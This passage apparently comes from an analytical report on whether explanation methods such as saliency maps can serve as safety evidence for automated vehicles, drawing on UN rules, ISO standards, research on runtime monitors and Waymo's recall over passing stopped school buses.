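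The forum adopted the same rules under two agreements, as AFP reported in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The version for the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation No. 185, and countries that apply it accept each other's approvals. The version for the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has the support of the United States and China but doesn't include mutual recognition of approvals. Before the vote, the US Department of Transportation asked the public in its *Notice and Request for Comment* how the text could relate to future US action.

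As of October 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. An official of the UN working party told AFP that he expected it to enter into force in January 2027, whereas UN News said this would happen about one month after adoption. The January date seems more likely, because governments could still object under a notification that the United Nations (2026) sent on 30 July.

A separate document is to give recommendations that help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules and decide what evidence to use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes this document as a draft, with a revised version expected in September. Advice on when to accept an explanation as evidence would fit there.

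Industry standards raise the issue of explanations more directly. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the then-current versions of two of them. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic parts, and requires engineers to trace each safety requirement through to the design. This is difficult with a neural network, since nobody can point to the weights that implement "stop at a red light". ISO/PAS 21448 covers hazards that arise without such a fault, for example when a system misinterprets a scene. It treated the network as a black box and suggested improving its performance and robustness.

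Mohseni and colleagues considered using saliency maps to restore some of the missing traceability. But they noted that nobody had proved the methods complete enough for this, and that designers mainly used them to improve networks rather than to support a safety assessment.

US law can require an explanation after an incident. In December 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, sent the robotaxi company Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) about cars that had passed stopped school buses. For each incident, NHTSA demanded video alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, plus a brief explanation of the decision-making behind any collision or potential violation. Where the video didn't make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision.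 Failing to respond could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day.

A saliency map could be one of those additional views, but the letter contains no request for one, or for Waymo to show that its explanations are faithful.

### The cost of errors at each stage

The same check can be useful at one stage of a car's development and unsuitable at another, because the costs of a wrong verdict differ:

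| Use | Cost of a false pass | Cost of a false alarm | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in development | The fault remains, but later tests may find it | Engineers investigate or retrain a sound network | Hours or days |
| Choosing test scenes | Testers miss the dangerous scene | A few wasted simulations | Hours or days |
| Supporting release | An unsafe car reaches public roads | A delay, and pressure to make the maps look better | Days or weeks |
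| Monitoring on the road | The car carries out a wrong decision | Unnecessary braking, which can itself cause a crash | A fraction of a second |
| Investigating an incident | The cause remains in every car in the fleet | Engineers change the wrong part | Weeks |

Such a check is probably most useful for choosing test scenes, since a false alarm wastes little testing and a correct warning can save a lot. Suppose a fault appears in one in 1,000 encounters with a traffic light. A run of 500 randomly chosen simulations would have a 61% chance of missing it. If a saliency map suggests that the network depends on queues, and the fault appears in one in 20 encounters at empty junctions, 50 simulations of empty junctions would have only an 8% chance of missing it. The engineers should keep some random scenes as well, in case the map is misleading.

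Computing time hardly matters before release, when nobody is waiting for the answer, but the 450 network runs for the occlusion map described earlier may take too long on the road. Mohseni and colleagues cite a method for estimating PilotNet's uncertainty that needs 128 runs per image. If each run took 11 milliseconds, the time given earlier for one run of PlanT, 128 runs in sequence would take 1.4 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 20 metres in that time.

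In *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, a plan for doctoral research within the KI Wissen project, Keser (2023) says that existing explanation methods cannot run in real time. This is probably too sweeping, since a gradient map needs only one forward and one backward pass. Keser's stronger objection is that a checker that starts only when the network reports an object can catch false detections but not missed ones. If the network overlooks a red light, the checker has nothing to examine. The fuzzy-logic monitor for pedestrians avoids this problem by looking for limbs in the activations, whether or not the detector has reported a person.

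False alarms are a further problem for monitoring. If a monitor checks ten decisions per second and wrongly flags 1% of them, it produces 360 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce this number but let more real errors through.

Mohseni and colleagues also describe their own monitor, a second network that learns to predict a PilotNet model's errors from its saliency maps. Such a monitor could work even if the maps were unfaithful, as long as they looked different when the steering was about to go wrong. Its success would therefore not be evidence that the PilotNet model follows a rule.

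### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. By late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 cases of Waymo's driverless cars illegally passing school buses, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

The cars had detected the buses but still drove past them. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta in which the car first stopped for the bus, then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, gives Waymo's explanation for this kind of behaviour. Waymo's system includes features that stop the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In some cases,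 the system determined that a car yielding to a school bus might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to this behaviour.

This system could easily have passed a saliency check on its decision to stop. In the recalled behaviour, the car was stopping or had already stopped for the bus, so a faithful map of that decision would probably have highlighted the bus. A map of the later decision to move off might have highlighted the bus too, because in some cases the bus was the vehicle the car was supposedly impeding. Both maps would look reasonable even though the second decision was illegal, because a saliency map can highlight the right object without showing what the system inferred about it.

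A check on intermediate conclusions would have been more informative. Engineers could have recorded whether the system judged that it was impeding a priority vehicle, then searched for scenes where it made that judgement while the stop arm was extended. They could then have changed the judgement to "not impeding" and observed whether the car stayed where it was. The recall report doesn't specify whether a neural network or hand-written code made this judgement, so a saliency map of it may not have been possible.

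The timing of the fault also matters for a safety case. The priority features were already present, but the fault appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Any explanation check on the previous release would have tested a system without this fault. An engineer could have run both releases in the same simulated encounters with stopped buses, using the earlier one as a control. If the scenes had included the conditions that triggered the fault, the difference in behaviour would have revealed it without any explanation method.

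Waymo found the cause in October 2025 while analysing an increase in how often its cars passed buses. It updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, but violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of them from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

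The assistant's answer was wrong, and the car moved after receiving it, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The log of the exchange revealed the assistant's mistake, which a saliency map of the car's cameras could not have done. The map might have helped explain why the system needed to ask about a bus whose signals were active, which the preliminary findings don't establish.

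NHTSA later opened another investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the November update had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that most of the incidents occurred after the update. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The later incidents may have had a different cause from the one in the recall report. If so, a correct explanation of the first fault could still have given false reassurance about the repaired system.

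### Should explanations count as safety evidence?

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) argue in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that explanations can contribute to the safety analysis of a driving system, although researchers have mostly treated them as a way to earn public trust. The case is strongest for end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands. In a modular system, which has separate parts for perception and planning, engineers can often trace an error to the part that made it. An end-to-end network has no such parts to inspect, so an explanation may be one of the few clues available. Atakishiyev and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have examined the safety benefits.

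Part of the disagreement comes from what people count as an explanation. Atakishiyev and colleagues include saliency maps, but also counterfactual explanations, which show how the output changes when someone slightly alters the input, for example by repainting a red light green. An engineer could therefore accept the repainting test as safety evidence and agree with them about explanations in general, but still give saliency maps very little weight.

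Behavioural tests show directly whether the car stops, and a regulator can repeat them without trusting the manufacturer's choice of explanation method. But Mohseni and colleagues consider accuracy on test sets clearly insufficient for safety-critical uses, because real scenes can differ from the tested ones. Supporters of explanations can fairly say that some argument has to connect the tested scenes with the untested ones. Paired scenes usually support that argument better than a saliency map does, although engineers first have to think of the right pair.

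Formal verification would avoid sampling by proving that a network obeys a rule for every input in a defined range. Mohseni and colleagues point out that this is very hard for deep networks, partly because their inputs have so many dimensions. It also requires an exact specification, and nobody has a formula that defines "red light" in terms of pixels. Proofs are more practical for small models with few inputs. For a planner that receives the light's state as a single value, engineers could try to prove that "red" always leads to a stop. The proof would not show that the perception software had identified the colour correctly, which would need separate evidence.

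The remaining alternative is to design the system so that people can read its intermediate conclusions. Keser sees promise in models that base their decisions on named concepts, but warns that such models depend on the quality of those concepts and can lose important details. Because its system had readable conclusions, Waymo could state the mistaken judgement in one sentence in its recall report, which would have been much harder with a network that outputs only a trajectory. But the system had been making that judgement on public roads for weeks before engineers identified it, and they looked for it only after the number of violations had risen.
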